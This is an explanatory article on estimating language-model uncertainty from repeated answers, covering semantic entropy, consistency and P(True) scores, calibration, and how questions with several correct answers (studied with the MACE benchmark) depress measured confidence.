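# Questions with Many Correct Answers Mistaken for Model Uncertainty

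## How is a language model's doubt read off its repeated answers?

Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to score how far a reader should trust a language model's answer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so the wording alone is little help in telling them apart. One large family of methods asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. These methods treat agreement as a sign that the model knows the answer and disagreement as a sign of doubt. They do fairly well on trivia and school mathematics but go wrong on questions that have more than one right answer.

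### Sampling an answer distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question $x$ and the text written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a complete answer $s$, made of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

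To write an answer, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. With a setting called temperature near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same question can end in different answers. A long series of runs shows the model's *answer distribution*, the probabilities with which it gives each distinct answer. Long series cost money, so researchers often estimate the distribution from just ten answers.

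The usual measure of spread is entropy, $-\sum p \log p$ over the possible outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy computed on the raw text of the answers also counts differences in wording. If a model sometimes answers "France's capital is Paris" and sometimes "Paris is France's capital", the two sentences count as two outcomes, even though the model names the same capital every time. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed taking the entropy over meanings instead, and named the result *semantic entropy*.

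### Semantic entropy, worked through

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" ten times and answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy over these four strings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, is 1.28 (using natural logarithms), which is high for a model that named the right city nine times out of ten.

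The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group, or *semantic cluster*, if each entails the other, meaning that each follows logically from the other when read as a reply to the question. The comparison has to include the question because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. Kuhn and colleagues made these comparisons with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right on 92.7% of those from one question set and 95.5% of those from another. The example has two clusters, Paris with nine answers and Lyon with one.

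Each cluster $c$ then needs a probability. The simplest estimate is its share of the sample, here 0.9 and 0.1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c) = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If all ten answers had meant Paris, $H$ would be 0. Ten answers spread evenly over five cities would give 1.61, and ten different cities would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The base of the logarithm is arbitrary. Some studies use base 2, which turns 0.33 into 0.47, and others use base 10, which turns it into 0.14, so cut-offs from papers that use different bases can't be compared without conversion.

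Counting is the "discrete" version of the method. The original version adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. Companies that sell access to a model do not always provide these probabilities.

Both the sampling and the grouping introduce errors. Ten answers will often miss the rarer meanings, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based figure is too low on average at the usual sample sizes. Strict two-way entailment raises the figure, because it separates answers that differ only in detail. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so a model that sometimes gives the date and sometimes the year looks undecided. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals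 for LLM Routing*, found a worse case. Their model named Canberra as the capital of Australia in nearly every sample but added different invented facts, and the entropy was close to its maximum. They fixed this by reducing each reply to its bare answer before grouping.

### The 2023 and 2024 papers

Researchers mostly judge such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For semantic entropy, answers with lower entropy rank higher.

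Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available models, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a given passage. With ten answers per question from the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than entropy over wordings. On TriviaQA, the ten answers fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, so on trivia most of the signal comes from the number of different meanings among the answers.

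A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), from the same Oxford laboratory, published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in *Nature*. They ran broader tests but made a narrower claim. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that sampling the model again would have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation in one run and a neighbouring one in the next. The method cannot detect an error that the model absorbed from its training data and repeats every time.

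Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The tests counted every wrong answer, including consistently wrong ones, so the 0.790 probably understates the method's performance on confabulations alone. The study also introduced the count-based version, which performed about as well as the original and could be used on GPT-4, whose token probabilities OpenAI did not release at the time. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people, broke them into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and measured how much fresh answers to those questions varied. This variation identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

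### What people use it for now

The standard use of semantic entropy is still to flag false answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares detectors of false or unsupported output, includes semantic entropy and treats a higher value as a higher risk. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, but still lists errors that a model makes consistently and confidently as hard to find.

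Setting a cut-off on a detector's score turns it into a rule for abstaining. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about medical images, fifteen times each, and discarded every question whose answers had an entropy above 0.3 (in base 10). Accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on those that remained, but only 334 remained. The remaining errors included one with an entropy of 0, in which the model wrongly called a scan "noncontrast MRI". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a simpler rule on picture-based questions, abstaining whenever no answer appeared more than five times in ten. The rule's decisions had a slight negative correlation with the correct decisions (−0.109, where 0 is chance), apparently because the model's answers varied with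 ambiguities in the images.

The other common use is routing, in which a small, cheap model answers first and passes the question to a larger one when its own answers disagree. Mudgal (2026) gives an example in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Five runs of a small model on a multiple-choice question gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. This exceeded the cut-off of 1.34, so the question went to a larger model, which correctly chose B. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) applies the same idea to several small models, passing the question to a larger model when their answers differ in meaning.

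How much routing helps depends on the questions and on the cost of the repeated runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy identified a small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, and routing by it beat passing on the same number of questions at random by up to nine percentage points. But with ten runs per question, routing cost about 39% more than sending every question to the large model. With five runs it cost less, and the entropy ranked the questions almost as well. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, the entropy seemed equally effective, but a count of the digits and operations in each problem did just as well without running any model.

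### Other confidence scores

*Token-level entropy* averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the positions in a single answer. In Mudgal's tests of small models, it was below 0.01 in 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, whether the answers were right or wrong. In the multiple-choice example, the token entropy of the answer "D" was 0.000, so the model should have kept answering "D" when run again under the same conditions, but it did not. The study probably generated or measured the single answer differently from the repeated ones, so the low entropies need to be interpreted with some care.

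*Response consistency* is a confidence score that measures how much repeated answers to one question agree. In its simplest form, it is the share of runs that give the answer being judged, which is 0.9 for Paris in the example above. It can be computed without calculating entropy or having access to the model's internals.

*P(True)* is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "True". Showing the model several of its other answers beforehand improved the estimate.

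*Stated confidence* is even simpler. The prompt asks the model to rate its confidence, commonly from 0 to 100, and the user takes the number as written.

None of these wins everywhere. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ran many such scores on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. Three of them compare as follows in AUROC:

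| Score | TriviaQA, LLaMA-3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, LLaMA-3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.735 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.833 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.652 |

Semantic entropy works best for the weaker model on both the trivia and mathematics sets. For the stronger model, stated confidence works best on trivia, and P(True) works best on mathematics by a wide margin.

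### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Calibration* measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a model gets five questions right and five wrong, and a score assigns 0.3 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But the score is poorly calibrated, since the answers at 0.3 are always right, and a user who discards anything below 0.5 loses all five of them. If the score instead assigns 0.5 to all ten answers, its calibration is perfect because half of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no answer above any other.

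Kadavath and colleagues summarise miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between confidence and observed frequency. For the score with 0.3 and 0.1, the gaps are 0.7 and 0.1, so the average is 0.4.

Semantic entropy can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, and converting it into a chance of being right requires a further mapping, normally fitted to questions with known answers. Response consistency is easier to mistake for a probability because it always falls between 0 and 1. An answer given in six runs out of ten may not be 60% likely to be right, even if the score ranks answers well.

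### What the spread is supposed to measure

Statisticians distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model does not know, and more knowledge would remove it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on English and used in a language that was rare in its training data. More text in that language would help. In question answering, *aleatoric uncertainty* is the variation among correct answers, which remains however much the model knows. Anyone deciding whether to trust an answer wants to know the epistemic uncertainty. Entropy over a model's answers does not separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues say they do not try to separate them in their analysis.

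The sampling methods do without the separation because they assume that if a model knows the answer, its outputs should converge, a premise that Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. People who use the methods also tend to take convergence as a sign of knowledge, which is a less reliable inference. One of the small models in Mudgal's study, Gemma 3 1B, gave the same wrong answers so consistently that its entropy stayed near zero and the router had no signal to act on. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that the answers of models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain.

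The premise that a model will answer consistently when it knows the answer is reasonable for a question with a single right answer. Two answers that differ in meaning cannot both be right, so a model whose answers vary in meaning must be wrong some of the time. The premise fails when several answers are right, and the usual tests were poorly suited to showing this. Wang and colleagues point out that in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and Mintaka, three standard question sets, each question has one correct entity, as in "Who wrote Hamlet?". BioASQ, the biomedical set among the five that Farquhar and colleagues used, is an exception. McCabe and colleagues report that it has between 1 and 15 reference answers per question.

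## Why do several right answers look like ignorance?

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about painkillers. When asked "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?", a model correctly answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 runs. When asked "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?", it also answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs, naming acetaminophen in 6 and ibuprofen in 12. For either question, an answer picked at random from the 20 has a 90% chance of being right. Yet the response consistency of acetaminophen is 0.9 for the Tylenol question and only 0.3 for the headache question.

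The score depends on which answer the user judges. Ibuprofen scores 0.6, so a system that always returns the most common answer would report 0.6 rather than 0.3, which is still well short of 0.9. Response consistency estimates the chance that another run would give the same answer, and this equals the chance that the answer is right only if no other answer is right.

Several right answers can look like ignorance even without repeated sampling. The question "Name one person who received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1995" has two right answers, Martin Lewis Perl and Frederick Reines. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with "Martin" or "Frederick" and then gives the rest of the correct name a probability of 1. Each full name has a probability of only 0.5, even though the model's answer would always be correct. Scores that average over tokens fall less. If a name takes three tokens,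 the geometric mean of their probabilities is about 0.79.

### Splitting the entropy

The probability of a valid answer, written $v$ below, is the total probability that a model gives to all valid answers together, where a valid answer is one that is correct or acceptable for the question as asked. Each valid answer $a$ has probability $p(a) = v\,q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is its share among the valid answers. Since $\log p(a) = \log v + \log q(a)$, the valid answers contribute

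$$-\sum_{a\ \text{valid}} p(a)\log p(a) = -v\log v + v\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{valid})$$

to the entropy. The invalid answers contribute the same expression with $1-v$ in place of $v$. Adding the two gives

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{valid or not}) + P(\text{valid})\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{valid}) + P(\text{invalid})\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{invalid})$$

where $H(\text{valid or not}) = -v\log v - (1-v)\log(1-v)$. This is exact, provided that no semantic cluster mixes valid and invalid answers. For the two painkiller questions, with the two wrong answers counted as one cluster and natural logarithms, it gives:

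| Part of the entropy | Tylenol question | Headache question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or not | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variety among valid answers | 0 | 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.57 |
| Variety among invalid answers | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The 0.33 measures doubt about whether the answer is right, and it is the same for both questions. The extra 0.57 is harmless, because the user gets a working painkiller either way. Variety among invalid answers is more concerning, because it usually means the model is guessing. If the two wrong answers had differed, both totals would have been 0.07 higher.

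Semantic entropy measures only the total variation in meaning among a model's answers, which includes harmless variation among correct ones. This harmless part is zero for trivia questions with one right answer, as long as the clustering works, but it adds to the total when a question has several right answers. Wang and colleagues convert entropy into a confidence score with the formula $e^{-H}$, which gives 0.72 for the Tylenol question and 0.41 for the headache question.

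Even the "valid or not" part is an imperfect guide to trust, because it is 0.33 both when 90% of the answers are valid and when 10% are. A user wants to know $v$ itself, and calculating it requires knowing which answers are valid.

Farquhar and colleagues encountered harmless variation when they tested GPT-4's biographies. If they asked the model to rewrite a sentence, one version might describe the person's family and another the person's profession. The versions differed in meaning but did not contradict each other. Asking questions about single claims avoided the problem, because most of those questions had one answer.

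### The 1/m limit

Suppose a question has $m$ valid answers and the model is equally likely to give any of them. Its confidence in each valid answer is then at most $1/m$, even if it never makes a mistake. With four valid answers, the limit is 0.25. A rule that discards answers with confidence below 0.5 would therefore discard every valid answer to such a question when there are three or more. Converting entropy to a confidence score with $e^{-H}$ doesn't help, because a model that never errs has $H = \ln m$ here, which gives $1/m$ again.

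The top answer's score is lowest when all the valid answers are equally probable. If the model favours one of them, that answer's score can be higher, as with ibuprofen's 0.6. But extra right answers are a problem for any confidence score, because they make a question easier to get right while lowering the limit. Wang and colleagues found that measured confidence fell as accuracy rose.

A model that is guessing can have exactly the same scores as one that knows several right answers. Suppose two models are asked to "Name one country through which the Danube flows". One answers Germany, Austria, Hungary and Serbia equally often and is always right. The other answers France, Spain, Belgium and Denmark equally often and is always wrong. Both have an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and a top confidence of 0.25. The "valid or not" part of the entropy is 0 for both, because each model's answers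 are either all right or all wrong. The entropy comes entirely from variety among valid answers in the first model and among invalid answers in the second, and the two cases can't be told apart from the four equal shares. In base 2 the entropy is 2 bits, which is above the 1.34-bit cut-off of the router in Mudgal's example, so the router would send the question to a larger model in both cases, although only the second model needs correcting.

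### Kinds of multi-answer question

A multi-answer question is one for which two or more answers with different meanings are each correct. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, sort questions by two properties. A question is underspecified if it leaves out something that would settle which answers count, and well specified otherwise. Its valid answers are finite if someone could list them, at least approximately, and infinite if one can only group them into types, such as themes or strategies of proof. They give one example of each combination:

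| | Finite | Infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Well specified | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" | "Write a poem about AI" |
| Underspecified | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |

The Danube request is well specified and has a finite set of right answers. No further detail about the user would change which countries are right, and anyone can check an answer against a map. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) classifies tasks by whether variation is welcome, and treats variation in answers to factual questions as error. That is reasonable when a question has one right answer, such as the capital of France, but wrong for the countries on the Danube, because different answers can all be correct.

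Small changes of wording can move a question out of this group. The table's example about the 2025 laureates has several correct answers if it asks the model to name one, but only one complete answer if it asks for a list. A model that lists only the physicists in one run and only the chemists in another has given two incomplete answers, so the variation is a fault.

The headache question seems to ask for any member of a known set, but whether variety in the answers is harmless depends on a fact the user left out. Doctors generally advise people on blood thinners to avoid ibuprofen. If the user takes blood thinners, ibuprofen is no longer a valid answer and $v$ drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The total entropy stays at 0.90 because the sampled answers haven't changed, but now 0.61 of it is doubt about being right and the other 0.29 is variety among invalid answers.

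The problem is more obvious when a question's wording is ambiguous. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call uncertainty about what a question means "denotational uncertainty" and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty about the answer. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" Joe Biden is right for the days before 20 January and Donald Trump for the rest of the year. Adding "in March" would leave one right answer, so any remaining spread in a model's answers would come from error.

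Cole and colleagues point out that both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same question, and the presidential example shows how hard they are to tell apart. A model that has information about the handover might alternate between Biden and Trump because it interprets the question differently each time. If a model's training data end before the 2024 election, it might alternate between the same two names because it has no information about who won. The two models could give identical answers, and only a follow-up question that specifies a date would distinguish them.

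Advice, code and stories have no finite list of answers. The usual measures don't work for stories because ten runs will normally produce ten different ones, so the entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 whether the stories are good or bad. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, class this variation as aleatoric. *More Is Not More* (2026) takes the same view of opinion questions, attributing their high semantic entropy to the existence of several reasonable viewpoints.

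However, some parts of an open-ended reply should not vary. Dhingra considers the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Replies from different runs may reasonably suggest medication or therapy, but they should agree on which doses are dangerous and which drugs interact. A single entropy over whole replies mixes the acceptable variation with the alarming kind, so telling them apart requires breaking the replies into separate claims.

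A different difficulty with code is deciding what counts as the same answer. Dhingra notes that programs may be written differently as long as they produce the same correct result. A user who wants a sorted list would count two sorting programs that use different methods as one answer, but a student comparing methods would count them as two. Grouping the programs by what their text means would be wrong for the first user, who would do better to run both and compare the output.

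Questions with checkable answers can also have more than one correct answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) divides tasks into eight categories, four of which have verifiable solutions, and warns that even tasks in those four may have several. For example, Kirsten and colleagues cite a survey documenting at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, so a model could give a different proof on each run and be right every time.

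Such questions seem to be common in ordinary use. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 short English questions that people had asked GPT-4 models. It labelled 288 as having several but countable valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, or 75% in all. This probably overstates the share with several *correct* answers, because the researchers told GPT-4o to count any question that different people could answer differently, and some of those answers could be wrong. But even if the true share were half as large, such questions would still be common.

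### Spread as a sign of ambiguity

Some researchers use the spread of answers to judge the question instead of the model. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect when a system should ask the user for clarification. Their example pairs the question "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?" with a text that mentions a 2016 song by Dami Im and a 1966 album by Simon & Garfunkel. If a model keeps giving both names, they take this as evidence that the question is ambiguous.

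Wrong answers also raise the entropy, so the researchers didn't rely on the entropy of all the answers. They asked a model several times to list every plausible answer, counted how often each one appeared, and calculated the entropy again without the rarer ones. A small classifier, trained on variations of six examples, then used these figures to judge whether the question was ambiguous. With Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, the classifier was right 64.6%, 61.6% and 70.8% of the time on three question sets. Asking the same model directly whether a question was ambiguous did about as well as guessing. On the set where the classifier reached 70.8%, a simpler rule based on entropy reached 62.0%, so separating frequent answers from rare ones seems to help, though the classifier was still wrong on nearly three in ten of those questions.

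The method assumes that right answers come up often and wrong ones rarely. This is plausible when the model is given a text that contains the answers, as in these experiments. It is less safe when the model answers from memory, because a wrong answer may then be frequent and a valid one rare.

One research group takes high entropy to mean that the model lacks the answer, while another takes it to mean that the user should rephrase the question. Either can be right, because uncertainty and variety among valid answers both raise entropy. But both can be wrong about the Danube request. A model that names four of the countries has the relevant knowledge, and the request is clearly worded, so asking the user which country they had in mind would be pointless.

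*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also treats high entropy as a sign that a task is difficult or ambiguous. Several models spread their ratings widely when judging whether "Students who study more tend to get better grades" is a causal statement, a question on which people could reasonably disagree. But a small model had low entropy when it misread "bug" in a text about software.

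### When the answers do not vary

A model can also give the same answer every time to a question with hundreds of valid answers. Kirsten and colleagues asked Llama 4 one hundred times to "Write a short article about a well-known physicist", and it chose Stephen Hawking every time, so the entropy over the people named was 0. They then repeated the request in fresh conversations, each time listing the people already named and asking for someone else. Over 100 rounds, the model named 58 different valid physicists.

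Hawking is a valid answer, so high confidence would have been justified here. But the zero reflected a strong preference for one name and didn't measure how many physicists the model could name. A second model that could name the same 58 physicists and picked among them evenly would have an entropy of 4.06. A third that could name only Hawking would have an entropy of 0, just like Llama 4. Comparing models by their entropy on such questions therefore partly compares how strongly each one favours its first choice. Changing the temperature doesn't remove the preference. When Kirsten and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 1.5 for Gemini 3, the wording of the texts changed but the number of different people barely did.

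The more serious case is a wrong answer that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if its meaning stays the same in the model's most likely reply and in 15 further samples (*Too Consistent to Detect*). They tested semantic entropy on four models and two question sets. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is lowest when all the samples agree. A right answer can at best tie with a self-consistent error, and it looks less certain than the error if the model's right answers vary in meaning at all.

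Ranking answers by entropy works worse when a question has several right answers. A model that alternates between acetaminophen and ibuprofen has higher entropy than one that recommends the same useless remedy every time, so an entropy filter would discard the good advice first.

Larger models still have this problem. In Tan and colleagues' tests, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Common misconceptions are one likely source of self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an average of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58.

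Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also makes wrong answers agree more often, which leaves less disagreement to reveal mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model on five question sets with reasoning on and off, without changing the models' weights. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

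## How far does measured confidence fall as the right answers multiply?

To measure the effect, researchers need questions that differ only in how many answers are right, along with a complete list of those answers, because a correct answer missing from the list would count as an error. Wang and colleagues found no existing question set that met both conditions. WebQuestions includes questions with several answers but takes the answers from a database with gaps. SATA-Bench has complete lists, but it is multiple-choice, so the model never has to come up with an answer itself, and the number of right options varies haphazardly. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published their own set, MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation).

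### The MACE questions

MACE has 12,000 questions in six areas: award winners, political office-holders, administrative divisions of countries, types of number, rivers and languages. In each area, 500 questions have one right answer, 500 have two, 500 have four and 500 have six. Every question begins with "Name one". For example, a question might ask for one person who received the Pritzker Prize, an architecture award, between 2011 and 2014. It has four right answers because the prize went to one person each year. Narrowing the range to a single year leaves one right answer and barely changes the wording. The questions about administrative divisions use a range of land areas in the same way, and the number questions use a numerical range. A single river rarely has the required number of countries on it, so the river questions can name up to three rivers and accept any country on any of them.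 The language questions work the same way.

The answers outside mathematics come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Its records are often incomplete, so Wang and colleagues discarded most of the 33,519 subjects they started with, which were particular awards, offices, countries, rivers and languages. They kept the better-known ones, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and then applied rules meant to catch gaps. An award, for instance, needed an unbroken yearly record with one winner a year. This left 2,546 subjects. Annotators then checked whether each list of answers was correct and complete, which reduced the number to 2,061. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 out of 1. The paper's own example, the two physicists who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize, would break the one-winner rule, so either it is only an illustration or the filtering missed some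 awards.

The study tested nine models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of LLaMA-3.1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. To compute the scores that need repeated answers, each model answered every question 20 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged whether an answer matched the list and whether two answers meant the same thing. When people checked 300 of these judgements, the chance-corrected agreement was 0.92.

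The 15 confidence methods include semantic entropy, response consistency, P(True) and stated confidence. Most of the others are variants of these. For example, one weights each sampled answer by the model's stated confidence in it, and another shows the model several candidate answers before asking whether its own is true.

### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

The paper gives its main results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The table shows its accuracy and seven of the scores, as percentages averaged over the six areas:

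| | 1 right answer | 2 right answers | 4 right answers | 6 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Response consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, converted by $e^{-H}$ | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Average token probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 |
| P(True) with candidate answers shown | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
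| Confidence rating from a second prompt | 63.6 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

When only one answer is right, average consistency is 3.3 points above accuracy, which is close to calibrated, though errors on individual questions can cancel out in the average. Consistency is 6.5 points below accuracy with two right answers, 19.7 below with four, and 25.8 below with six. Confidence based on semantic entropy, $e^{-H}$, goes from 12.8 points above accuracy to 16.5 below, but this gap means less because $e^{-H}$ is not a fitted probability.

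If the model had spread its answers evenly over six valid ones, consistency would have been about 17%. The measured 35.9% suggests that the model usually favours some of them, although repeated wrong answers would also raise the figure.

The P(True) scores barely change as the number of right answers grows. Wang and colleagues say this is because checking one proposed answer doesn't require the model to choose among alternatives. But the scores are far too high throughout. Plain P(True) exceeds accuracy by 31.3 points with one right answer and by 13.8 with six, and the gap narrows mainly because the model gets more questions right. A fixed score of 79% for every answer would have done just as well on this comparison. When the model is shown candidate answers, P(True) is still 26.2 points too high at six right answers, about as far above accuracy as consistency is below it.

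The average token probability falls too, even though it is calculated from a single answer. To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy over the 20 most likely first tokens. It rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for those with six. This fits the earlier example of the two Nobel laureates, where the model splits the probability for the first word between their first names.

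### Luck, vague knowledge and wider ranges

Accuracy rises partly because a model needs less knowledge to answer a question that has more correct answers. Suppose a country has 20 administrative divisions and a model picks one at random. It has a 5% chance of being right if one division falls within the stated range of areas, and a 30% chance if six do. Vague knowledge is also more likely to be enough. The architect Toyo Ito won the Pritzker Prize in 2013. A model that dates his prize a year early is wrong if it names him as the 2012 winner, but right if the question asks for a winner from 2011 to 2014. Questions about several rivers let the model choose the one it knows best. Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty as comparable across the four groups, which is true of the wording but not of the chance of guessing right.

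The miscalibration is still real, because a lucky answer counts as right. But luck does affect the explanation for the fall in consistency. A wider range of years adds valid names, but it may also add wrong ones that the model might plausibly give. Splitting the entropy into variety among valid answers and variety among invalid ones, as in the painkiller example, would show how much each contributes, but the reported averages combine them. Wang and colleagues inspected individual cases and attribute the fall to variety among right answers. They are probably mostly correct, because errors became rarer as consistency fell.

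The model's confidence fell less sharply on questions about administrative divisions than on those about rivers or languages. The model also had less knowledge of administrative divisions, so it may have had fewer right answers to alternate between.

### Mixing the four kinds of question

A chatbot receives questions without a label saying how many answers are right. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled questions with one, two, four and six right answers in equal numbers and recalculated the AUROC of each score. For LLaMA-3.1-70B it changed as follows:

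| Score | Only questions with 1 right answer | All four kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| Average token probability | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| P(True), from repeated verdicts | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| P(True), from token probabilities, candidates shown | 0.760 | 0.711 |

The scores decline, but all but one stay above chance, although Wang and colleagues use the word "collapse". Semantic entropy loses about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, and consistency loses about a sixth. Only the confidence a model states when it lists its top few answers ends up near 0.5, which is chance.

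The ranking gets worse because a right answer to a question with six right answers may now score below a repeated mistake on a question with only one. The size of the loss depends on the mix of questions, and it would be smaller than in this equal mix for a service that mostly handles questions with a single right answer.

For this model, consistency ranks answers better than any form of P(True), even in the full mixture. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, P(True) read from token probabilities scores 0.770 in the full mixture, compared with 0.713 for consistency. Checking an answer separately can therefore be worth the extra computation for some models, even when the resulting confidence score is badly calibrated.

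### The fall is steeper in larger models

Consistency drops by 0.154 in LLaMA-3.1-70B as the number of right answers goes from one to six, but by only 0.056 in the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model loses 30% of its initial consistency and the smaller one loses 16%, a smaller relative difference because the larger model starts higher. The table gives the figures for all nine models, in percentage points. The last two columns show a correlation that Wang and colleagues use to explain the pattern.

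| Model | Consistency, 1 right answer | Consistency, 6 right answers | Fall | Correlation with coverage, 1 right answer | Correlation with coverage, 6 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1 | 51.9 | 1.2 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.7 | 61.0 | 1.7 | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.9 | 61.2 | 3.7 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.4 | 59.8 | 5.6 | −0.62 | −0.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.0 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
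| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 51.3 | 35.9 | 15.4 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
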